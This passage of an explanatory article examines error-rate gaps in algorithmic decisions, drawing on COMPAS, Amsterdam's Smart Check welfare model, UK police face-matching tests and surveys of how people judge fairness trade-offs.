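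The base-rate term in the three-term split depends on which group's base rate is used as the weight. It is +2.9 points, nearly the whole 3.2-point gap, with black defendants' base rate and −2.0 points with white defendants' base rate. The split therefore can't be used to determine where the gap comes from.

For violent crime, the differences in FPR and FNR have the same directions and similar sizes, but the total-error gap is 15.7 points. Few defendants in either group went on to commit a violent crime, so false negatives add little to total error, and each group's total error rate is close to its FPR. Total error is also a poor standard for such a rare outcome, because predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have been wrong about only 13.9% of black defendants and 9.1% of white defendants, far fewer than the score misclassified at this cut-off.

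The gap also depends on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false-positive rates for any crime fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The difference between the rates roughly halved, but their ratio rose from about two to about three.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS and now trades as equivant, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the journalists' statistics did not account for the two groups' different rates of reoffending. The company argued for predictive parity instead. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so these scores were about equally reliable for both groups.

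ProPublica reports the same two percentages but describes them as how often the algorithm "correctly predicted recidivism", so they are easy to mistake for overall accuracy. The gap was somewhat wider among defendants with low scores, of whom police rearrested 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants.

Both sides' figures were right, and Chouldechova's identity explains how both could be. But the identity doesn't show that a court should accept the difference in false-positive rates.

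### Re-arrest as a label

Court records show only the reoffenders whom the police caught. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending if it led to a jail booking, and left out traffic tickets and failures to appear in court. It matched people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and estimated from a sample of 400 that about 4% of the matches were wrong.

ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders because ProPublica applied the cut-off for screening dates incorrectly. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the error, lowering the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the false positive rate, false negative rate or overall accuracy.

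Undetected crime is harder to correct for, and it could reverse the total-error gap. Suppose police never arrest one in five reoffenders, regardless of group or score. Some apparent false positives would then be people whom COMPAS rated correctly but the police didn't catch. Counting all reoffenders, arrested or not, lowers the error rate from 36.2% to 30.5% for black defendants and from 33.0% to 32.6% for white defendants. The rate for black defendants goes from about 3 points above the rate for white defendants to about 2 points below it. The change is larger for black defendants because COMPAS gave a medium or high score to a larger share of their reoffenders.

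If police instead miss a fifth of white reoffenders and no black ones, the gap rises only slightly, to 3.6 points. The true gap in total error could therefore favour either group, depending on how much crime goes undetected in each. As with the wrong labels in the loan example, a random loss of reoffenders from the records leaves FNR unchanged. But arrests may not be random. If officers watch people with high scores more closely, they will catch a larger share of the reoffenders among them, and the score will look more accurate than it is.

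### Amsterdam's choice of error measure

Amsterdam tried to deal with bias in its welfare algorithm before it went live. The city began designing the algorithm, Smart Check, in 2019 to select which welfare applications an investigator should examine. Applicants under investigation may have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit. The city gave the model's code and a breakdown of its mistakes to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which published its audit as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

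The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". The inputs did not include nationality or gender. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the labels came from the city's own staff, and the city admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement.

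The city chose to equalise the *false-positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group. This equals (1 − p) × FPR, one of the two parts of the group error rate. The city left out the other part, applications with real problems that the model missed, because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and a missed problem puts no such burden on the applicant.

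The first version of the model gave these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The group error rates follow from the other figures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | +18.5 |
| False-positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | +4.0 |
| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% | +18.0 |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% | −6.3 |
| Group error rate | 42% | 40% | +2 |

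As with COMPAS, the groups' false positive rates differed greatly, but their total error rates differed only slightly. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, but missed problems more often in applications from Dutch people.

The false-positive share also understates the difference between the groups for applicants who had done nothing wrong. It divides the wrong flags by the whole group, including people whose applications had problems and so could not be wrongly flagged. In these data, only about 40% of the non-Dutch applications were free of problems, compared with 53% of the Dutch ones. A city could equalise the false-positive share and still leave blameless people in one group more likely to be investigated. The share is practical to measure, though, because the city only has to investigate the applications that the model flags.

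### Reweighting the training data

The city compared the model with its caseworkers, which few developers of such systems do. The model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, while caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model's worst result was by type of nationality. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

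To correct this, the data scientists reweighted the past cases used in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to all other cases. This made a non-Western nationality, or anything correlated with it, a weaker sign of a problem application.

On the test data, this nearly removed the difference in false-positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports found that the difference in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially, as did the disadvantage of full-time parents, which the city had not measured.

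The impossibility theorems don't prevent a developer from narrowing several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. In the first version of the model, for example, flagging fewer blameless non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gaps in FPR, false-positive share and overall flagging rate.

### The live pilot

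In 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias reversed, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, with a difference of 22% for women. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

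The city gives a more favourable account on its research website, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. If the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, as Lighthouse Reports describes, there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare it with.

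"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 5.3. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the interval would only just exclude zero. A pilot of this size could therefore show a reversal between the sexes by chance, and small groups would be even harder to assess.

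Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients, so a cut-off that suited the training data flagged too many people in live use. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer needless investigations, but it is unclear whether it would also have closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

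The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed it since 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone was disproportionate. Stopping the model was defensible because it flagged too many people, but the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose mistakes had affected women and Dutch nationals more in the city's own tests.

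The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes it as treating almost all groups more equally than caseworkers do, which was the result before the pilot.

Amsterdam could at least look up applicants' nationality and sex, but other auditors lack such data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) develops a way to search for bias without it, and tests the method on a risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to check. Such a search can identify a set of people who fare unusually badly, but it can't give an ethnic group's error rate.

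### Classifying faces and matching them

*Gender Shades* (2018) provides one of the clearest examples of unequal total error, in face analysis. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that labelled a photographed face as male or female. The highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%, while the highest for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. Everyone in each of these groups had the same true label, so only one kind of mistake was possible in each group, such as labelling a woman as a man, and opposite kinds of mistake could not cancel out. The results are for products from 2018 and are weak evidence about current ones.

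Face matching software compares two photographs and scores how similar they are. A score above the cut-off counts as a match. In a police search, the software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known people. The search can miss someone who is in the database, or it can return the wrong person when the right one isn't there.

Testers report missed matches and false matches separately because combining them into one error rate requires a base rate, which here is the share of searches in which the person is in the database. That share depends on how police use the system, but in a laboratory test the testers choose it. The two mistakes also affect different people. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved, while a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

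The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search custody photographs. Its results show that the gap in total error depends on the base rate, here the share of searches for people who are in the database. At a cut-off of 0.80, searches missed 0.8% of Black people and 1.3% of white people who were in the database, and returned a false match for 5.5% of Black people and 0.04% of white people who weren't. If half of all searches are for people in the database, total error is about 3% for Black people and 0.7% for white people. If 95% are, total error is 1.0% for Black people and 1.2% for white people, so the gap changes sign even though the software is the same.

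The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face-matching software from many companies. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) reports NIST's finding that false-positive rates can differ between demographic groups by a factor of ten or a hundred. CaraComp sells face-matching software, and its summary does not name the programs or give their cut-offs. The figure therefore indicates how large the gap may be, but not how any particular product performs.

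### The British police tests

Police in the United Kingdom make about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software, made by a company called Cognitec, with photographs of 401 volunteers. Its reference database had about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. The table shows how often a search returned a false match when the person was not in the database, and how often it found the right person when they were:

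| Cut-off | White: false match | Asian: false match | Black: false match | Black women: false match | Black men: false match | Everyone: right person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
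| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Black women had by far the highest false-match rates at every cut-off below 0.90. This is not visible in the figures for Black people as a group, because Black men's rates were much lower. Younger people also had higher false-match rates. At a cut-off of 0.80, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

Raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.80 reduces the difference in error rates between Black and white people from 39 percentage points to 5.5, but increases the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate from about 4 to more than 100. The ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself. The rate for Black women at 0.80 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the 0.1% for white women.

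At a threshold of 0.90 there are no false matches, but the search misses 13% of Black people who are in the database, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. This gap matters less to the people searched for, who may not want to be found, than to victims, if the people who harm them are harder to identify.

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if, among other possibilities, the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so its verdict depends on the size of the test. At a threshold of 0.85, the false-match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. The test included only 60 Black women, so this difference was not significant, but the same difference might have been significant in a larger test.

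Real searches are probably less accurate than these figures suggest. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while police often start from CCTV footage. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which gives each search more chances to find a stranger who looks similar.

### The dispute over the cut-off

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Its documents show that the share of searches with a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

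That drop doesn't measure how much useful information the police lost, because a potential match can be right or wrong. In the laboratory test, searches with the strictest cut-off still found the right person 92% of the time. If real searches worked the same way, most of the lost matches would have been false. With blurred or badly lit photographs, though, correct matches also get lower scores, and a strict cut-off could remove many of them. The police could estimate how many correct matches they lost by checking a sample of the lost matches against the outcomes of the investigations.

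The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which cut-off was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test suggests that it was about 0.80 or lower. The *Summary* puts the chance of finding the right person at more than 99% "at the operational setting used by police", and in the laboratory's figures only cut-offs in that range reach that level. The differences in false matches at those cut-offs are large. The *Summary* says they affect some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with a false-match rate of 10% or more for Black women.

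Ministers had known since October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that officials had not told the office, which is the data protection regulator, despite regular meetings.

The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match. The laboratory did not test how well they do this, but police inspectors later examined it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of their findings from November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily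 on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. As of November 2025, police forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match.

Cognitec blames the age of the software. Police use version 5.5, and the company told Biometric Update that later versions, up to 5.9, had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. The government also promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*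 (2026), published shortly before the inspectors' findings.

Live face recognition scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. POST, the British parliament's research office, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026. Essex Police paused its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

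### What audits can show about cause

An audit can measure a gap without showing what produced it. To find the cause, an auditor has to change one factor at a time or rule out other explanations.

The British laboratory test ruled out some explanations for the high false-match rate among Black women. Its database had equal numbers of photographs from each ethnic group and sex, and the testers photographed all the volunteers with the same kinds of camera, so neither a shortage or surplus of Black women in the database nor worse cameras can explain the rate. The software may have learned from too few photographs of Black women, or the photographs may have captured less detail in darker skin, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Running the same photographs through version 5.9 would at least show how much the rate depends on the software.

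In actual use, the people whom police search for also affect who gets wrongly listed. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a cut-off of 0.70 as if the searches followed national arrest figures, and looked at the best match whenever the person was not in the database:

| | Share of arrests | Share of false best matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
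| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false matches is about nine times their share of arrests, which reflects the software's bias. But they make up a small part of the false matches because police arrest few of them. If police searched for equal numbers from each group, Black women would make up 37% of the false matches. An auditor who counted only the people wrongly listed would measure police priorities and software errors together.

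The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that regulators banned an American retailer from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The regulators noted higher false-positive rates in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities. The software could have been worse at recognising those customers, but poor cameras or badly chosen watchlist photographs in those stores could have had the same effect. Customers whom staff wrongly confronted had a legitimate complaint either way, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

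Statistical adjustment rules out other explanations less reliably than a controlled test does. ProPublica compared defendants with similar ages, criminal histories, charges and later arrests, and found that black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high COMPAS score. This does not establish that the score penalises race itself, because COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers that the comparison did not include. Some of those answers could differ between black and white defendants and account for the remaining difference. If so, a critic would have to argue that the courts shouldn't use those answers, or that the answers add nothing to the prediction.

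Amsterdam came closest to an experiment, because the city changed only the weights in the training data and compared results on the same test cases. The difference between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, so the weights caused that improvement. In the live pilot, the applicants were new and investigators knew that their decisions now had consequences. The reversal could have come from either change, from the correction itself or from chance. To narrow this down, the city could have scored the new applications with both versions of the model and sent a random sample of them to investigators who did not know which ones either version had flagged.

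## What people judge to be unfair error

Amsterdam's officials decided that needless investigations mattered more than missed problems, and ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which of COMPAS's error figures to compare. Researchers have put similar choices to members of the public. Few people choose equal total error when they are also shown other criteria, but many will give up some accuracy to shrink a gap in misclassification if that is the only gap they are shown.

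### Picking the more discriminatory algorithm

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to compare pairs of invented algorithms. Each question showed the race, sex and true label of ten people, along with both algorithms' predictions for them. The two algorithms in each pair made the same number of mistakes. Participants picked the one they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

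One hundred people answered questions about predicting crime, and 100 about predicting skin cancer. Each answered up to 20, and a program picked the questions that would best separate four criteria. It matched a participant to a criterion if their answers made that criterion more than 80% likely:

| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal total error | 0% | 3% |
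| Equal false-negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

Srivastava and colleagues had predicted that people would want equal false-positive or false-negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

Participants' choices may have matched demographic parity most often partly because it is the easiest criterion to check. A participant only has to look at who gets a positive prediction. One explained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", which takes no account of who did reoffend. To judge total error, a participant has to compare ten predictions with ten true labels and count the mistakes for each group. Srivastava and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with 20 participants in which the screen displayed the figures for every criterion. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 participants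 for crime, but only 9 for cancer. They describe both results as majorities, although 9 of 20 is less than half.

They also surveyed people about three algorithms. One was right about 99% of men and 89% of women, another about 92% and 90%, and the last about 86% of both. Participants put more weight on accuracy for skin cancer than for flu symptoms, and more for jail time than for bail. They may have cared no less about equality when the stakes were high, but refused to make everyone worse off, since the only algorithm without a gap was wrong more often about both sexes than either alternative.

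### Choosing between two flawed models

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked people to compare rates instead of individuals. They told 502 Mechanical Turk workers that a city was considering a model to decide which defendants get bail. Each worker compared bar charts of two models that differed in two of four properties: accuracy, false positives, the share of defendants granted bail, and whether the model used race. Each model was satisfactory on one of the two properties and unsatisfactory on the other.

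One pair set equal total error directly against equal false-positive rates. The favoured race comes first in each cell:

| | Equal false positives | Equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79%, 53% | 61%, 61% |
| Wrongly denied bail | 35%, 35% | 24%, 45% |

When the models disadvantaged black defendants, 57% of participants preferred equal false positives and 18% preferred equal accuracy. When they disadvantaged white defendants, the figures were 54% and 15%. The rest were unsure. Most participants therefore accepted a 26-point gap in total error to avoid a 21-point gap in wrongful denials. But they also had another reason to choose the model with equal false positives, because its accuracy rates of 79% for one group and 53% for the other average 66%, which made it look more accurate overall than the alternative.

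Opinion was more divided on most of the other pairs. When white defendants were at a disadvantage, 47% preferred equal false positives and 16% preferred equal chances of bail, but there was no significant preference when black defendants were at a disadvantage. These results conflict with the strong support for demographic parity in the earlier experiment, and Harrison and colleagues suggest that the different displays may explain why. On a bar chart, wrongful denials are as easy to see as approvals. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) similarly warns that people comparing many individuals at once become more sensitive to how researchers display the data.

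Some participants thought a model could be unbiased and still unfair. One saw no bias in a model that wrongly denied bail to 35% of each race, but thought the error rate was too high. Most people who compared a model with equal accuracy to one with equal false positives would have preferred a human judge to either.

### How much accuracy people will give up

Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, asked directly about a gap in misclassification. Their 1,975 participants roughly matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each made 12 choices about lending, insurance or healthcare. One algorithm ignored group membership and was more accurate, but misclassified women, people of colour or people with disabilities more often. The other treated the groups' outcomes equally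 but was less accurate. The table shows how often people chose the equal algorithm:

| | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size of the gap in misclassification | 47% | 53% | 61% |
| By loss of accuracy | 65% | 56% | 39% |

Party affiliation mattered as much as the numbers did. The estimated chance of choosing the equal algorithm was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans.

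The questions left out each group's error rate, which could have changed people's answers. In one sample question, the first algorithm was 90% accurate and women were "20% more likely to be misclassified than men". The second had equal impact on both groups and was 80% accurate. If "20%" means percentage points, there are as many women as men, and equal impact means equal total error, then the first algorithm misclassifies no men and 20% of women. The second misclassifies 20% of both, so women are no better off. If "20%" instead means a fifth more likely, the first algorithm's error rates are about 9% for men and 11% for women, and the second makes both groups much worse off.

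Mourali and colleagues recognised that the percentages were abstract, and used counts in a second experiment with 594 people. In one version, the more accurate algorithm wrongly refused loans to 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups, so women clearly gained from it. Estimated support for the equal algorithm rose from 29% to 73% as the gap between men and women under the more accurate algorithm grew from 4 points to 20. Support fell from 83% to 15% as the loss of accuracy grew from 2 points to 15. These gaps are in false-negative rates, though, so the second experiment gives little evidence about total error.

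People gave much less weight to a gap that they had to calculate themselves. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024), about 9,000 Americans chose between judges, bank managers and algorithms. Each profile showed the rate of crime or loan default that resulted from the decision-maker's mistakes. It also showed separate false-positive rates for white people and minorities, but not the difference between them. In the crime scenario, removing a 20-point difference influenced choices about as much as lowering both rates by 3 points.

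Yet about a quarter of the participants said that fairness was their top priority. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have felt that they ought to mention it. Having to subtract one group's error rate from the other's may also have led participants to give the difference less weight. But people who spent longer on the survey or had a college degree gave it no more weight than others did. Participants did care more about false positives among minorities than among white people, which may reflect some of their concern about race.

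### Beliefs about where a gap comes from

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* that people judge a gap partly by what they think caused it. Participants read about a cancer detector for two unnamed races. In one example, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three joint models, which were 88% accurate for both races, 83% accurate for both, or 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B.

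Participants rated equal accuracy as fairer when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they didn't know how accurate those models were. When the separate models differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint model that kept the difference. This is odd, because a joint model with 88% accuracy for both races would be more accurate for race B and no less accurate for race A. However, the statistical evidence that participants rated that model lower was weak. Tong and colleagues think participants used the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that a fair procedure could produce such an improvement.

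The amount of training data affected the ratings too. When the better-served race had more data, the three models' ratings did not differ significantly, perhaps because participants suspected the gap came from a shortage of data on the other race. When the better-served race had less data, participants more clearly favoured keeping the gap. Only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey completed it and passed the checks, and most had a technical background.

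The infra-marginality objection rests on a similar intuition, that unequal error can be acceptable if one group's outcomes are harder to predict. The experiment suggests that some people share this intuition, at least when they know the baseline.

### People whom the decisions could affect

Most participants in these experiments had nothing to lose from their answers. Tong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour.

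Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, worked in person with 26 people without AI expertise, who stood in for credit applicants. The participants chose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each, and how large a difference to allow. They wanted to protect far more characteristics than the law does, used different measures for different characteristics, and generally set stricter limits than experts do. Some preferred to design their own measures. The study is good evidence of how people reason, but 26 people are too few to show how common each view is.

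Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans in 2025 about hiring, mortgages, health insurance and prison sentences. Some participants chose between a system that favoured one group but was otherwise correct and systems that showed less favouritism but made more mistakes. Their preferences depended heavily on the scenario. Many regarded an unfair result as an inaccurate one, so they did not see a clear choice between fairness and accuracy. Bosri and colleagues didn't know which participants had faced such decisions themselves, and they asked about favouritism rather than a gap in error rates.

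Surveys of people a real system has misclassified would be more informative. Evidence from outside the United States is also scarce, since all the experiments here with at least 100 participants used American samples.

### Weighting false positives and false negatives

Total error counts a wrongful detention and a wrongful release as equally bad, which may be why so few people choose it. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) assigns a loss of α to each false negative and β to each false positive. In its cancer example, α should be much larger than β, because a doctor can follow up a false alarm with another test, but missing a cancer delays treatment.

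The same weights turn the error-rate gap into a *cost-weighted gap*:

D_cost = [α × p_A × FNR_A + β × (1 − p_A) × FPR_A] − [α × p_B × FNR_B + β × (1 − p_B) × FPR_B]

If α and β are both 1, this is the ordinary gap. Other weights can reverse its sign. Suppose a court uses a risk score on 100 defendants from each of two groups, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful detentions (false positives) | 12 | 6 |
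| Wrongful releases (false negatives) | 10 | 20 |
| Total, counting both equally | 22 | 26 |
| Total, counting each wrongful detention as three | 46 | 38 |

If wrongful detentions and wrongful releases count equally, the gap is −4 points and group B appears worse treated. If a wrongful detention counts three times as much, the weighted gap is +8 per 100 defendants and group A appears worse treated. The sign changes once a wrongful detention counts more than 5/3 as much as a wrongful release. If one group had more of both kinds of mistake, it would appear worse treated under any positive weights.

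Surveys can give a rough idea of the weights people use. In Bansak and Paulson's crime scenario, the crime rate influenced choices more than either group's false-positive rate did, and they conclude that harm to society mattered most. But splitting false positives by race made each rate look less important. A one-point cut in both false-positive rates together had slightly more influence than a one-point cut in the crime rate. Bansak and Paulson also acknowledge that the measures may not be directly comparable.

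### What surveys can settle

Surveys can show which measures people recognise as fairness and whether they would accept the trade-offs each requires, but only for the options that researchers offer. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) had 837 American crowd workers choose between job-matching models and calculated how much weight each person gave to seven measures. Yokota and Nakao sorted participants into five clusters with different priorities, which a single average would have hidden. Equal total error was not among the seven measures, so the results can't show whether any cluster would have favoured it.

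Surveys cannot establish which measure is right. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this kind of research treats human judgement as a "ground truth" for fairness, even when the researchers say they are only describing opinions. The objection is convincing, because even if most people accepted more wrongful detentions in one group in return for less crime, the people wrongly detained would still have a complaint. What the majority thinks can also depend on who is surveyed, as the difference between Democrats and Republicans suggests. Harrison and colleagues warn developers against settling such questions by a bare majority, since many people would be unhappy with either choice.

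### What legal rules measure

American tests for discrimination in hiring usually compare selection rates rather than error rates. Under the four-fifths rule in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978), a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that selects the same share of two groups could pass this test even if it makes many more mistakes about one of them. An April 2025 executive order made cases based on unequal impact a low priority for federal agencies. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, but sets no metric or maximum gap. The Act comes closest to the error-rate gap in Annex IV, which requires technical documentation to include the system's accuracy for specific groups. As of December 2026,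 these duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.
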